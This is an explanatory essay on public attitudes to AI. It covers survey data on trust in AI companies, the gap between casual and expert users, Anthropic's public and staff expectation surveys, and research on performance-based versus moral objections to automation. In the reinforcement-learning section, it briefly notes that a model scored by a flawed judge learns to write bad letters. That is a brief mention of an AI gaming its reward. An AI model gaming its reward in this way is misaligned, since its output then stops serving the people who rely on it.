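Distrust is more widespread when pollsters ask about the organisations in charge of AI. The surveys in the table below have different sponsors. Pew is a subsidiary of The Pew Charitable Trusts, a foundation that provides most of its funding. Quinnipiac University conducted its September 2026 poll with its own schools of computing and business. The AI company Anthropic (2026) paid for the Anthropic Public Record, for which YouGov surveyed 51,993 Americans aged 16 and over from its online panel in November and December 2025. The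 last row comes from a November 2026 survey that Ludwig (2026) reports for Pew in *Few Americans have confidence in tech company leaders*.

| Whom people judged | What they would trust them to do | Result | Survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| US companies | Develop and use AI responsibly | 59% have little or no confidence | Pew Research Center |
| US government | Regulate AI effectively | 67% have little or no confidence | Pew Research Center |
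| AI companies | Make decisions about AI's development and use | 15% trust them | Anthropic |
| Federal government | Make decisions about AI's development and use | 20% trust it | Anthropic |
| Independent experts | Make decisions about AI's development and use | 43% trust them | Anthropic |
| Leaders of AI companies | Nothing specified | 24% have a lot of trust or some, 74% little or none | Quinnipiac University Poll |
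| Leaders of tech companies | Act in the public's best interests | 33% have confidence | Ludwig |

Between 15% and 33% of respondents gave positive answers about companies and their leaders, partly because the questions differ. Someone could think a company fairly honest and still not want it to decide how AI develops. Anthropic's 15% is a share of a total that includes people who skipped the question or didn't know, so the other 85% don't all distrust AI companies. Still, AI companies came last among the institutions in Anthropic's survey, and tech leaders came last among the groups in Pew's.

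YouGov asked a broader question in November 2026, as one of its daily questions: "How trustworthy, in general, do you rate the leaders of major AI companies?" A respondent who considers these leaders truthful but doesn't expect them to put the public first could rate them as trustworthy for YouGov and still be among the two-thirds who didn't express confidence in Pew's survey. Distrust of the industry extends to Britain, where YouGov's *How do attitudes towards AI companies compare to other industries?* found that most people have a negative opinion of AI firms, though tobacco and gambling firms are far less popular.

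Politics affects these answers too. The share of Americans with little or no confidence in AI companies was 59% in both 2024 and 2026, but it fell from 60% to 53% among Republicans and rose from 59% to 65% among Democrats. Confidence in the government's ability to regulate AI also rose among Republicans and fell among Democrats, so the change probably has more to do with who is in power than with the companies' products.

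Anthropic has an obvious interest in a survey about AI companies. Given the answer, it probably didn't tilt the question about trust in its own favour. But 71% of respondents also wanted the government involved in developing and regulating AI, and Anthropic presented that result alongside its own proposals for mandatory independent safety testing. A poll by Quinnipiac, which sells no AI, is therefore a useful check. It found even broader support for outside control, with 86% in favour of making AI companies meet independent safety standards even if this slows development, and 9% against. Respondents weren't told who would write the standards, however, and people may like the idea of independence more than they would like any actual body. The same goes for the unspecified "independent experts" in Anthropic's survey.

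At least 51% of Anthropic's respondents wanted the government involved without saying they trusted the federal government to make the decisions. These positions are compatible, because someone can think the government is a poor regulator and still not want AI companies to regulate themselves. Many people also want the courts to hold companies to account. When Anthropic asked what would best make AI benefit humanity, 47% put legal liability for harm among their top three choices, and 29% chose independent watchdogs with real power.

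The roughly 6% of respondents who used AI every day both at work and at home trusted every institution, including AI companies, more than the public did. Yet 74% of them wanted the government involved, slightly more than the 71% of all respondents. This offers little evidence that demands for regulation will fade once people get used to AI, as some supporters expect, although these early users may differ from those who take it up later.

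### Proof that answers a different doubt

In Anthropic's survey, 75% thought AI was at least as good as humans at research, and 15% trusted AI companies to make the decisions. So at least 60% rated AI that highly without saying they trusted the companies. When supporters show these people another impressive test result, they are repeating what these people already believe.

The same thing can happen with the scan when a supporter cites a trial in which the tool found 95 of 100 tumours. The patient who expects the company to sell her scans can accept that figure and be no less worried. She may worry more, because a tool that good will soon be in every hospital and she won't be able to avoid it. A ban on selling scans, with a heavy fine for breaking it, would reassure her more than a trial in which the tool found 99 of 100 tumours. An opponent can make a similar mistake by citing a lawsuit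 against the company as evidence that the tool misses tumours.

Distrust of the company can also lead to doubts about the tool, because the accuracy figures often come from the company that sells it. Some people similarly take AI companies' warnings about their own products as advertising. An independent test could reassure a patient about the figures, though not about what happens to her scans. It wouldn't help a patient who suspects that her doctor never looked at the scan, but the doctor could show her the scan and point out what he sees.

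## Different experience of what AI can do

The patients in the scan example were judging a tool they had never used. Most people have used some kind of AI, but a free chatbot that plans a holiday gives a very different impression from an agent that works on a company's software for hours. People who disagree about what AI can do may therefore be describing different products.

Andrej Karpathy, a researcher who used to work at OpenAI and led Tesla's AI team, wrote on X in April 2026 that two groups with different experience of AI were "speaking past each other". The first group had tried the free version of ChatGPT at some point in the previous year and laughed at its mistakes. Karpathy's example was a viral video in which OpenAI's voice mode couldn't sensibly answer whether to walk or drive to a car wash. The second group paid for the newest agents, such as OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's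 Claude Code, and used them professionally for programming, mathematics or research. They had seen these agents finish work that would normally take days or weeks.

Karpathy based this on his own social media feed, not on a survey. He also belongs to the second group. Axios' *The three realities of AI* reports that he spends 16 hours a day giving commands to agents. But he thought both groups accurately described what they had seen, and he joked that the enthusiasts were the most prone to "AI psychosis". He said the gap exists because many people judge AI by old or free models and because recent progress has been fastest in technical work.

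### Old models and free ones

The programmer Simon Willison, who quoted Karpathy's post on his blog, explained that the voice mode did so badly because in April 2026 it still ran on a much older and weaker model. That model's stated knowledge cutoff was April 2024. People expect the AI they can speak to to be the smartest one, so they had no reason to suspect that they were testing a product two years out of date.

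Even an expert's experience can go out of date within months. In October 2025, Karpathy said coding agents had been "net unhelpful" when he was writing nanochat, a small program for training a chatbot. The following February he wrote that "coding agents basically didn't work before December and basically work since". A programmer who tried an agent in October and gave up would have agreed with him, but if she hadn't tried one again by spring, she would have belonged to his first group, despite her technical job.

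### Why code improves faster than advice

Karpathy's second cause has to do with how companies train their models. Much of the recent progress comes from *reinforcement learning*, in which a model attempts a task many times and a score for each attempt determines how the model changes. For a programming task, it works roughly like this:

1. The developers give the model a task, such as writing a function that sorts dates, along with a set of tests that a correct function would pass.
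2. The model writes many different versions, say 64.
3. A computer runs the tests on each version and scores it 1 if it passes and 0 if it fails.
4. The training program adjusts the model so that it becomes more likely to write what led to a pass and less likely to write what led to a failure.
5. The developers repeat this with a very large number of other tasks.

Nobody has to read the 64 versions. If the task were to write a letter of condolence, someone would have to read them all, which would take over two hours at two minutes each, and a second reader might well prefer different ones. Developers can train another model to judge the letters, but if that model gives high scores to bad letters, the first model learns to write bad letters.

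In a November 2025 post that Willison reproduces, Karpathy named three conditions for this kind of practice. The model must be able to start again from the beginning, make many attempts, and have each one scored automatically. Advice on whether to leave a job meets none of these conditions. The person can't go back and make the other choice, it may take years to find out how the decision went, and no program can score the result. The automatic tests that make it easy for a programmer to check the model's work therefore also help the model improve.

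Karpathy adds that AI companies assign most of their people to programming tools because these are worth more to business customers than better everyday advice. He gives no figures for this, and companies could change their priorities. His point about training is stronger because it would hold whatever companies chose to sell.

Someone who mainly asks a chatbot for recipes and help with emails may therefore have noticed little change in a year when programmers saw a lot. She could pay for the best model and still be only mildly impressed.

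### Who uses the strongest tools

Many people use AI, but few use the tools that impressed Karpathy's second group. Axios' *Haves, have-nots and know-nots* reported in July 2026 that, by OpenAI's figures, more than 50 million of ChatGPT's more than 900 million weekly users pay for a subscription, or about one in 18. People who run coding agents are a small fraction of those who pay. These figures cover only one company and may leave out workers who use a strong model through their employer, but they would have to be very wrong for advanced use to be common.

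Surveys also suggest that many people use AI without relying on it much. Rainie and Anderson found that about two-thirds of American adults used AI weekly, up from 52% in early 2025, but 18% said it already heavily influenced their daily routine. Another 45% expected it to within five years.

*We're living in an AI twilight zone* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) contrasts two typical people. A mid-career manager has little time to experiment, uses AI to search and to write better emails, and doesn't understand the excitement. An Anthropic employee works with rapidly improving models all day and spends evenings discussing with colleagues whether AI will cure cancer or destroy humanity. The manager can't fully catch up by buying a subscription, because AI companies work with new models weeks before they release them. Some models never reach the general public. In July, only a few organisations had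 access to Mythos, Anthropic's most powerful model.

A new user also needs practice. Experienced users attempt harder tasks and succeed more often, according to a March 2026 Anthropic report cited by Axios. This may be partly because people who fail at first stop using AI, but the finding suggests that an afternoon with the best model won't give the manager the employee's experience.

### People who understand AI and still object

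Axios divides people into three camps: power users, who run agents around the clock; doubters, who know AI as a glitchy chatbot; and resisters, who understand AI and believe they know where it is heading, but want nothing to do with it. The first two closely match Karpathy's two groups. The camps are a journalist's categories, and nobody has measured how large they are. Axios connects resisters with protests against data centres, but someone can protest against a data centre because of noise or electricity prices without having any opinion on what AI can do.

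But some people who know AI very well object to how companies are developing it. In September 2026, the Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon resigned and accused the leading AI companies of "gambling with our lives", as VandeHei and Allen report. The head of alignment science at Anthropic, who stayed, agreed that AI could kill humanity and put the chance of this within a decade at more than 10%.

Ordinary users can also become more worried as AI becomes more useful to them. Anthropic's *What 81,000 people told us about the economics of AI* (2026) reports that the Claude users whose work sped up the most were more concerned about losing their jobs to AI. The survey included only people who had chosen to use Claude, so it can't show how doubters would react if they started using it. But Hartley and colleagues also found that workers who use AI more rate their own risk of losing their job higher.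 More exposure would probably convince many doubters that AI is capable, and some of them would then become resisters.

### Anthropic's surveys of the public and its staff

Anthropic came close to testing Karpathy's argument in August 2026, when it asked 10,980 American adults and 1,334 of its own employees mostly the same questions. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) presents the results. Some questions covered eight tasks, from writing an everyday email to making a Nobel-level scientific discovery. For each task, respondents said when AI would be able to do it as well as a skilled professional, whether or not anyone would use AI for it.

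The two groups had similar views of what AI can already do, according to PyTorchKR's *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (2026), a Korean summary of the report. But they differed greatly on how much AI helps them and on what it will be able to do by 2030.

| Question | US adults | Anthropic staff |
|---|---|---|
| With AI, a task takes a quarter of the time or less (US figure: adults who use AI at work) | 26% | 59% |
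| AI will be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030 | 39% | 91% |
| AI will be able to do at least 80% of my current work by 2030 (US figure: workers) | 5% | More than half |
| Average share of my working time that AI could cover by 2030 (US figure: workers) | 28% | 75% |

The agreement about present ability is a problem for Karpathy's argument, because he thought people disagreed about it. His first group may be loud on social media but a small part of the public. People may also know from the news what AI can do, even if their own chatbot has never done it. And the public's average could match that of Anthropic's employees even if half the public greatly underestimated AI and half greatly overestimated it. The survey therefore shows that the public on average doesn't rate today's AI much lower than the employees do, but many individuals still may.

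The difference in time saved fits Karpathy's argument much better. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that by August, AI agents were working six hours for every hour an employee worked. Even employees in non-technical jobs would have needed half their working week to read everything their agents produced. For people who work like this, an AI that does 80% of their current job by 2030 is a fairly small step, while it would be a complete change for a manager who uses a chatbot to improve her emails.

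But Anthropic also saw gains in work that a computer can't test, closing more sales per salesperson and processing more contracts. Its employees have the newest models and colleagues who can show them what to do, so access and practice may matter as much as the type of task.

### From time saved to economic growth

Small differences in experience can lead to very different forecasts, because the time people expect to save depends on both how much of their work they think AI can help with and how much faster they think it makes that work. Suppose a worker thinks AI can help with 28% of her work and halve the time it takes (the halving is an invented figure). She expects to save 14% of her week. Someone who thinks AI can help with 75% of his work and cut the time to a quarter expects to save 56%, four times as much.

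Sacher and colleagues did a more elaborate version of this by entering each person's answers into Anthropic's model of the economy. According to PyTorchKR, the public's median answers implied that the American economy would grow by 5.4% in 2030, while the staff's implied 17.1%. Beliefs about time saved contributed most to the difference. Respondents didn't forecast these growth rates themselves, and a different model would produce different rates from the same answers. Still, 5.4% is about twice the American economy's usual growth rate, so the public doesn't appear to think AI is useless.

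In both groups, people who expected AI to do more of their own work also expected higher unemployment, and Sacher and colleagues found that the link was very similar. They think the groups differ in their experience of AI rather than in their theories of the labour market. If so, a supporter who persuades a colleague that AI will soon do most of her job may also persuade her to expect more unemployment. The surveys don't prove this, because they compare different people instead of following the same people as they change their minds.

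### What the surveys can't separate

Anthropic's employees differ from the public in more than their experience with AI. Someone who expects little from AI is unlikely to apply for a job there, so many employees probably expected rapid progress before they saw the company's tools. They may also own shares in the company. The survey asked everyone only once, so it doesn't show how much their experience changed their expectations. Surveying new employees in their first week and again a year later would show this.

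The company also has an interest in the result. It published the surveys on 16 October and, according to Anthropic's *Announcements*, started presenting its planned share offering to investors on 10 November. Investors will pay more for a company if they believe its employees see rapid progress coming. The finding that the public already has a similar view of what AI can do is somewhat more credible because its commercial value is less obvious.

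The two groups were also polled differently. The public sample came from an opt-in panel run by the polling firm Morning Consult, which weighted it to match the population. Anthropic polled its staff internally and didn't weight the answers. Only half of the public sample answered for 2030, while the other half answered for 2027. Between 12% and 21% of the public chose "don't know", depending on the question, and the researchers left these answers out. Counting them would lower the share who expect a Nobel-level discovery from 39% to between 31% and 34%. Employees couldn't choose "don't know", but they could skip questions.

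Morning Consult asked 7,613 adults again in September, and the 39% had risen to 44%. No other answer changed as much. In the weeks between the two surveys, news outlets widely reported warnings about AI from Anthropic insiders. The public's view of 2030 may depend a good deal on what people have just read, but such changes are too small to explain a gap of about 50 points.

### Experts and the public

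In a better-known comparison, Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* shows that 73% of AI experts and 23% of American adults expect AI to have a positive effect on how people do their jobs. The figures come from Pew surveys of 5,410 adults in August 2024 and 1,013 experts between August and October 2024, more than a year before Karpathy thought coding agents worked. They are evidence of how opinions differed then, but not of how people reacted to the tools of 2026.

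Stanford HAI describes this as a 50-point gap "on jobs alone", which is easy to misunderstand. The question was about how people do their jobs, not how many jobs there will be. When Pew asked about the number of jobs, 39% of the experts expected fewer and 19% expected more. Among the public, 64% expected fewer, so the gap was 25 points rather than 50. An expert could expect AI to make work more pleasant and also to leave fewer people with work.

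The experts' optimism depended on what AI would be used for. In medical care, 84% of experts and 44% of the public expected AI to have a positive effect, but only 11% of experts and 9% of the public expected one in elections. The experts were most optimistic where AI could do useful work for someone, and few were optimistic where people could use it to mislead others. But Pew defined experts as people who had written for or spoken at AI conferences, so most of them also have careers that benefit from AI.

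These questions are about AI's effects. The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict events, asked more directly what AI will be able to do. Public forecasts of AI's abilities matched those of experts in only 9% of cases, and where they differed, the public expected slower progress 71% of the time. The difference was modest for AI use at work, where the typical expert expected generative AI to assist with 18% of American working hours by 2030 and the public expected 10%. The summary at the start of Stanford HAI's chapter overstates the experts' figure as 80%. The chapter's text gives 18%, which fits the gap of about eight points that it reports.

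In one notable exception to their caution, the public gave AI a higher chance than the experts did of solving a Millennium Prize problem, one of seven famous mathematical problems that each carry a million-dollar prize.

### Mathematics in November 2026

On 21 November 2026, YouGov asked Americans whether AI would ever solve problems "that the best human mathematicians can't" (*Do you think AI will be able to solve math problems*, 2026). AI had already done so. The day before, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge had released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude, as Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026). The hypothesis, which concerns the distribution of prime numbers, dates from 1859 and is one of the Millennium Prize problems. The proof is written in Lean, a formal language for computer-checked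 proofs, and Lean's community certified it the day YouGov asked its question.

By then, answering "no" to YouGov's question was mostly a mistake about what AI could already do, even though the question sounds like it is about the future. Some people who said no might have missed the news or not believed it. Others might have taken "can't" to mean problems that no human could ever solve, and nobody can show that the Riemann hypothesis was one of those.

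The change began before the proof. Plus Maths' *AI versus mathematics?* dates it to the middle of May, when it became clear that AI could solve some of the hardest problems in mathematics. Close observers still disagreed about how far AI had come. At the end of August, Schneier and Rafi (2026) wrote in *AI Doesn't Mean the End of Mathematics—at Least Not Yet* that AI models were "nowhere near as capable as experienced academic mathematicians", although they granted that AI was producing stunning results. Less than three months later, that was no longer a reasonable view of AI's ability to prove theorems. Mathematicians also choose problems, develop theories and teach, and a single proof doesn't show how well AI does those things. But by 23 November, RealClearPolitics' *The End of Math?* (2026) was linking to an essay in which a mathematician asked what the news meant for people like her.

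The public's forecast about the Millennium Prize problems was better than the experts', which counts against the idea that people outside the field always underestimate AI. But this doesn't mean that the public understood AI better. Experts had been closer on many other questions, and people who don't know how hard these problems are have less reason to consider a solution unlikely.

Mathematics is also the clearest example of Karpathy's second cause, since a computer can check a proof just as it can test a program. The manager who reads about the Riemann hypothesis and then gets a clumsy email from her chatbot has no reason to doubt either impression.

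### Today, at work and in 2030

The public and AI company staff differ least about what AI can do today. Individual mistakes about this are often easy to correct. For example, someone who still laughs at the car wash video can ask a current model the same question.

Personal experience differs much more, with a 33-point gap on whether AI cuts the time for a task to a quarter. Neither side is necessarily mistaken here. A receptionist who spends most of her day greeting visitors won't save as much time as a programmer, even with the same subscription, so "AI hardly helps me" and "AI does most of my work" can both be accurate.

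The widest gap, at 52 points, is about a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, which nobody can settle with a demonstration now. A supporter can point out how quickly AI went from failing at small programming projects to proving famous theorems. An opponent can accept this and still doubt that progress will be as fast in work that a computer can't score. A new drug, for example, has to go through trials with patients, which take years and can't be quickly repeated thousands of times like a computer-scored task.

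## Objections that better performance would remove, and those it would not

Supporters who point to AI's rapid progress usually assume that opponents would drop their opposition if AI became good enough, and some would. A lawyer who avoids AI because it invents cases has a *performance objection*, which would fade if AI did the task well enough. A *principled objection*, such as a churchgoer's belief that a sermon has to come from a person, would remain however well AI did the task.

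Prindle Institute's *The Value of Human-Made Goods* mentions a novel that lost its eligibility for a French literary prize in September 2026 amid accusations that it was largely the work of AI. The novel was already critically acclaimed, so better writing wouldn't have kept it eligible.

A principled objection in this sense needn't rest on a moral conviction. An illustrator who loses commissions to AI may object only to the lost income, but better AI covers wouldn't change her mind.

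### 940 occupations, each rated twice

Friis and Riley (2025), in *Performance or Principle*, tried to find out how much of the resistance to AI at work comes from each kind of objection. They surveyed 2,357 American adults about 940 occupations, from file clerks to clergy. Each respondent rated ten occupations, so each occupation was rated by about 25 people. Respondents said whether they would support AI replacing people in the job, first with current AI and then with an imagined AI that does the job better than people and at a lower cost.

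The public supported automating 30% of the occupations with present AI and 58% with the better and cheaper AI. These are percentages of occupations, not people, and an occupation counts as supported when its ratings as a whole favour automation. A small change of opinion can therefore noticeably change the percentage. For example, if the cut-off were 4 on a seven-point scale and average support for automating an occupation rose from 3.9 to 4.1 (invented figures), the occupation would move into the supported group even though hardly anyone had changed their mind.

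People were much happier with AI that helps workers. HBS Working Knowledge's *People Are Mostly OK With AI Taking Over Many Jobs* (2026) reports that 94% favoured using present AI to assist human workers, and nearly 96% favoured using the more advanced AI this way.

Friis and Riley conclude that most resistance depends on how capable people think AI is. Berkman Klein Center's *People Are Mostly OK With AI Taking Over Many Jobs* (2026) goes further and attributes the resistance to doubts about feasibility, not to ethical objections about devaluing human labour. The figures don't quite support either statement. At first, 70% of occupations lacked support, and that share fell by 28 points when respondents imagined an AI that does better work than people at a lower price. If no occupation moved the other way, 60% of the occupations that lacked support at first still lacked it. Average support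 may have risen for many of these too, without reaching the cut-off.

Friis and Riley developed a scale of *moral repugnance* to identify the principled objections. Moral repugnance is the feeling that using AI for something is inherently wrong, whatever the benefits. According to Harvard Business School AI Institute's *Drawing the Line on AI Usage in the Workplace*, the scale covers concerns about human dignity, betrayal and things that nobody should ever do. Scores run from 1 to 7, and the table shows the occupations with the highest and lowest scores.

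| Most repugnant to automate | Score | Least repugnant to automate | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clergy | 5.91 | File clerks | 2.17 |
| Childcare workers | 5.86 | Search marketing strategists | 2.31 |
| Marriage and family therapists | 5.64 | Transportation planners | 2.38 |
| Administrative law judges and hearing officers | 5.62 | Switchboard operators | 2.52 |
| Athletes | 5.52 | Biostatisticians | 2.54 |

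Each occupation had only about 25 raters, so the small difference between a robot priest and a robot nanny doesn't show that people mind one more than the other. But the gap of more than three points between the top and bottom of the ranking is far too large to be chance.

About 12% of occupations were off-limits because people found automating them repugnant. That leaves roughly 30% that people didn't want to automate even with the better AI, but didn't find especially repugnant to automate either. HBS Working Knowledge lists nuclear reactor operators, sports medicine physicians and bakers among the jobs that technical advances alone wouldn't open to automation. Some respondents may not have believed that an AI could run a reactor more safely than people do. Others may have thought of the local baker's livelihood, which a better AI would only threaten more. The survey's hypothetical AI improved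 only in quality and price, and in both at once, so the results can't separate these reasons.

The researchers also compared how repugnant people find automating a job with how capable AI is of doing it. In what they call "moral friction zones", AI is capable but people reject it, as with school psychologists and fraud examiners. In "latent zones", people would accept automation that AI can't yet deliver, as with cashiers and conveyor operators. Most Americans accept AI in searching for financial crimes, but replacing a fraud examiner is very different, since the examiner may have to decide whether to accuse somebody.

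The jobs that people want to protect on moral grounds, which do not include file clerk, tend to be better paid and to employ more White workers and more women than other jobs do. Friis and Riley warn that public resistance could therefore increase economic and racial inequality while somewhat reducing gender inequality.

The survey didn't ask people about automating their own occupations, so the 58% is best read as the share of jobs they would let AI do when someone else holds the job. Riley told HBS Working Knowledge that it is easy to say this hypothetically and that people may be less comfortable once it happens.

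### Opponents who say nothing would change their minds

*The Moralization of Artificial Intelligence* (Oldemburgo de Mello, Côté and colleagues, 2026) seems to contradict the first study. It found that most people who oppose an application of AI would still oppose it if it had more benefits. The paper uses *moralization* to mean coming to treat something as a matter of right and wrong instead of taste or usefulness.

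The researchers first measured how often moral language appeared in connection with AI in 69,890 American headlines from 2018 to 2024. It appeared about as often as it did for vaccines and genetically modified food. According to another version of the paper, it surged after the launches of ChatGPT and the image generator DALL-E. But headlines show how journalists write, and readers may not share their tone.

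The researchers then surveyed representative samples of Americans about several applications, among them AI-generated art, legal tools and romantic companions. Depending on the application, between 6% and 44% were opposed. Most of these opponents showed three signs of moral conviction:

- *Consequence insensitivity*: they would oppose the application however great its benefits and however small its risks.
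- *Quantity insensitivity*: they thought a little of it as wrong as a lot.
- *Universalism*: they thought it wrong everywhere, even in a country where everyone accepts it.

In an earlier version of the paper, most opponents of AI art, AI companionship and legal AI disregarded risks and benefits. Chatbots, the fourth application studied, seem to have been the exception, with more of their opponents open to evidence.

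These answers are also hypothetical. Someone who can't imagine a romantic chatbot helping anyone may reject the premise that it would have great benefits and answer that she would never accept it. She might still change her mind if her widowed father became happier with one.

To see whether the attitudes affected behaviour, the researchers invited some participants back 75 or 573 days later for a grading task in which using AI could benefit them. AI use was 42% lower with each additional standard deviation (a measure of how widely scores vary) in a person's moralization score. If someone with an average score used AI ten times, someone one standard deviation above average would use it about six times.

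That is a large difference for an attitude measured up to a year and a half earlier to predict, so the survey answers are hard to dismiss as mere talk. But it doesn't prove that moral conviction caused the refusals, because people who dislike AI have probably practised less with it and may have expected less help from it. Many people with fairly strong moral doubts also evidently use AI anyway, since they still used it six times out of ten.

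People with moralized views typically gave practical reasons when they explained their opposition in their own words, which is a likely source of misunderstanding. For example, an opponent says that AI makes too many mistakes, a supporter shows her a model that makes fewer, and she moves on to another argument. He may decide that she was never serious about the first, but she may simply have several objections, and answering one leaves the rest in place. He could learn more by asking whether she would accept an AI that made no mistakes.

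### Why both studies can be right

Friis and Riley describe what their respondents as a whole think of each occupation, whereas the main result from Oldemburgo de Mello and colleagues describes only the people who object. In an invented example, 40 of 100 people favour an AI that gives legal advice, 40 are undecided and 20 oppose it. When a much better AI comes out, 25 of the undecided and five of the opponents come to favour it. Support among all 100 people rises from 40% to 70%, so resistance seems to have been mostly about performance. But 15 of the 20 opponents still oppose it, so most opponents seem to object on principle.

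Undecided people account for most of the difference between the two studies. They lower the measured support in the first because they don't yet favour automation, but they aren't counted as opponents in the second. A headline about "resistance to AI" could refer to everyone who doesn't yet favour automation or only to those who oppose it.

The share of the public opposed to each application ranges from 6% to 44%, which also limits how common principled opposition can be. If more than half the opponents of each application would never change their minds, they make up 3% to 6% of the public for the least opposed application and 22% to 44% for the most opposed. A company could ignore the smaller group without much trouble but would find it hard to ignore the larger one.

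Few people strongly condemn AI itself on moral grounds. Verasight's *Most Americans land in the middle on whether AI is moral* reports that 39% of 1,000 Americans surveyed in early 2025 chose the midpoint of a seven-point scale from extremely immoral to extremely moral. Another 36% leaned towards immoral, but only 8% chose "extremely immoral".

### One attitude behind many opinions

The moralization study concluded that a single general attitude underlies people's moral views of all the applications, but Eriksson and colleagues, among others, found that acceptance varies greatly with the use.

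They inferred the general attitude from correlations. If a person who condemns AI art is also more likely than others to condemn AI lawyers and AI companions, something may be influencing all three opinions. A statistical model with one hidden influence, or *latent factor*, treats each opinion like this:

opposition = average for the application + loading × general attitude + remainder

An application's loading measures how closely opinions of it follow the general attitude. If both are standardised, the model predicts that the correlation between opinions of any two applications equals the product of their loadings. For example, if the loadings were 0.8 for art, 0.7 for legal tools and 0.6 for companions, the correlations should be 0.56 between art and legal tools, 0.48 between art and companions, and 0.42 between legal tools and companions.

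Researchers can compare such predictions with the observed correlations and with the predictions of rival models. For example, if people had one attitude to creative uses and a separate one to professional uses, their opinions of art and music would correlate strongly with each other but only weakly with their opinions of legal tools. Oldemburgo de Mello and colleagues found that the one-factor model fit their data best.

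This model describes differences between people and allows each use of AI to have its own average level of opposition, so it is compatible with large differences between uses. The table shows how strongly four imaginary people oppose three uses of AI, from 1 (not at all) to 10 (completely).

| Person | Translating a menu | Writing a novel | Acting as a romantic partner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 1 | 3 | 5 |
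| Ben | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| Carl | 3 | 5 | 7 |
| Dora | 5 | 7 | 9 |
| Average | 2.75 | 4.75 | 6.75 |

All four people mind the romantic partner more than the novel, and the novel more than the menu translation. If a rating of 6 or more counts as opposition, nobody opposes the translation, one person opposes the novel and three oppose the romantic partner. A pollster would report that opposition rises from 0% to 75% depending on the setting. But Dora is always the most opposed and Ana always the least, so one general attitude explains all the differences between the four people, and a psychologist would report a single factor.

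In Pew's survey, education made a large difference to opinions of some uses of AI and little to others, so the gaps between people change with the setting. A general attitude toward AI can make someone more likely to object without determining their opinion of every use.

The factor also may not be purely moral. The statistics show that the opinions go together, but the "moral" label comes from the questions and the researchers' interpretation. Distrust of the companies behind AI would produce the same correlations, because it gives people a reason to dislike those companies' art generators, legal tools and companions alike. The earlier version of the paper took the single factor as support for the idea that moral attitudes come first and reasons later. Correlations between opinions can't show which came first, and the latest version concludes more cautiously that resistance is partly moral.

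### A principle that stays where it belongs

A survey about military AI separately tests whether principled opposition to one use spreads to others. For *Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026), Ipsos asked 9,000 people in nine countries, including China, Germany and the United States, how appropriate they found six military uses of AI. Three don't directly involve killing: finding supply routes in satellite images, recommending evacuation routes, and controlling drones that disrupt enemy communications. The other three, which do, are identifying targets for air strikes, suggesting attacks during combat, and running a defence system that finds and destroys enemy units without human intervention.

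Respondents also said how far they agreed with three statements of principle, one of which was that machines should never make life-and-death decisions without human control. If this principle affected people's views of military AI in general, those who agreed with it most strongly should have viewed all six uses less favourably.

Among people with similar views on AI's benefits and risks, on the use of force and on international affairs, support for the six uses together had practically no connection with the principle (a standardised coefficient of −0.02, where 0 means no link). The link was very slightly positive for the three non-lethal uses (0.04), but negative for the three lethal uses (−0.08) and for the system that kills without human intervention (−0.17).

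This is what one would expect if people's objections are sincere, since someone who believes that a machine shouldn't decide whom to kill has no reason to object when one recommends an evacuation route. The researchers add that the autonomous system in their question was defensive, and that a question about an offensive weapon would probably have produced a stronger link. The separate analysis of this system deserves a little less weight because they ran it only after seeing the main result.

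The autonomous system was the least popular use in all nine countries, but average support fell below the midpoint of 4 on the seven-point scale only in the United Kingdom (3.89). Many people must have accepted it despite some sympathy for the principle, so agreeing with a moral statement in a survey is clearly not the same as treating it as an absolute ban.

The belief that AI benefits society, however, was by far the best predictor of support for the six uses together (0.63) and even for the autonomous system (0.74). So a general attitude to AI seems to influence opinions across very different settings, much as the moralization study suggests, while a specific moral principle mainly influences opinions about the case it describes. Since the general attitude here was a belief about benefits, the single factor in the moralization study may also reflect a good deal of ordinary optimism or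 pessimism about AI.

Unexpectedly, people who saw greater risks in AI were slightly more favourable to its military use. Jungherr and colleagues suggest that some of them may want their own country to have a dangerous technology because its enemies will have it. Opponents of military AI could therefore increase support for it by stressing how dangerous AI is.

### Is it wrong to ignore the benefits?

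Michael Inzlicht, a University of Toronto psychologist and a co-author of the moralization study, considers this kind of opposition a failure of judgement. In Heterodox Academy's *Can We Think Clearly About AI?* (2026), the announcement of a talk, he argues that moralization makes people ignore evidence, give up benefits and treat an empirical question as settled. If an AI tool would help a doctor find more tumours, someone who refuses to look at the results may be letting patients die to keep a clear conscience.

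Victoria Oldemburgo de Mello, who led the study, also sees a disadvantage for the critics themselves, as suggested by the title of her June 2026 essay, *AI's Fiercest Critics Are Opting Out of the Conversations That Matters Most*. People who won't discuss how to use AI leave the decisions to those who will. But someone can refuse to use AI and still argue about how to regulate it, just as many pacifists take part in debates about defence.

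Refusing to weigh benefits is normal in some parts of life. Most people would object to a court that sold verdicts, even if it spent the money on hospitals and could prove that it saved lives. Asking them to look at the hospitals' results first would miss the point. According to Inzlicht's introduction to *Some Things Are Not Negotiable. Is AI One of Them?*, Oldemburgo de Mello (2026) accepts that an absolute moral stance on AI could be reasonable. She then asks whether it is, given what is known about AI and how moralization works.

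Pruss (2026) carefully argues for a principled objection in *We should not make human-like AI*. An AI that behaves like a human being either is a person or isn't. If it is, he argues, we shouldn't deliberately make it. If it isn't, he argues that we still shouldn't make it, because it evokes emotions that are only appropriate towards persons, including some that recognise another being's dignity. A more convincing imitation would strengthen this argument, because it would evoke those emotions more reliably.

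Pruss's argument doesn't depend on how useful the AI is, but people can still dispute it. They could deny that misplaced emotions do much harm, since readers cry over characters in novels without losing respect for real people. They could also deny that making an artificial person is always wrong. Someone who objects on principle can thus be open to persuasion even if performance figures wouldn't change their mind, so Inzlicht's charge of ignoring evidence doesn't apply to them very well.

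His charge is stronger against people who state a factual reason and then refuse to check it. Someone who says she opposes AI in medicine because it misses tumours has made a claim that trials can test, and she should care about the results. The general attitude also covers many uses of AI, which counts somewhat in his favour. Pruss's argument gives no reason to object to software that files documents, so a person who rejects art generators, legal tools and AI companions alike needs either a separate argument for each or one that covers them all.

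Such broad arguments do exist. A writer may believe that AI companies wronged her and thousands of others by training their models on books without permission. She would then consider everything built on those models tainted, however good it is. In the data, she would appear to have one general moral attitude, and this argument would be her reason for it.

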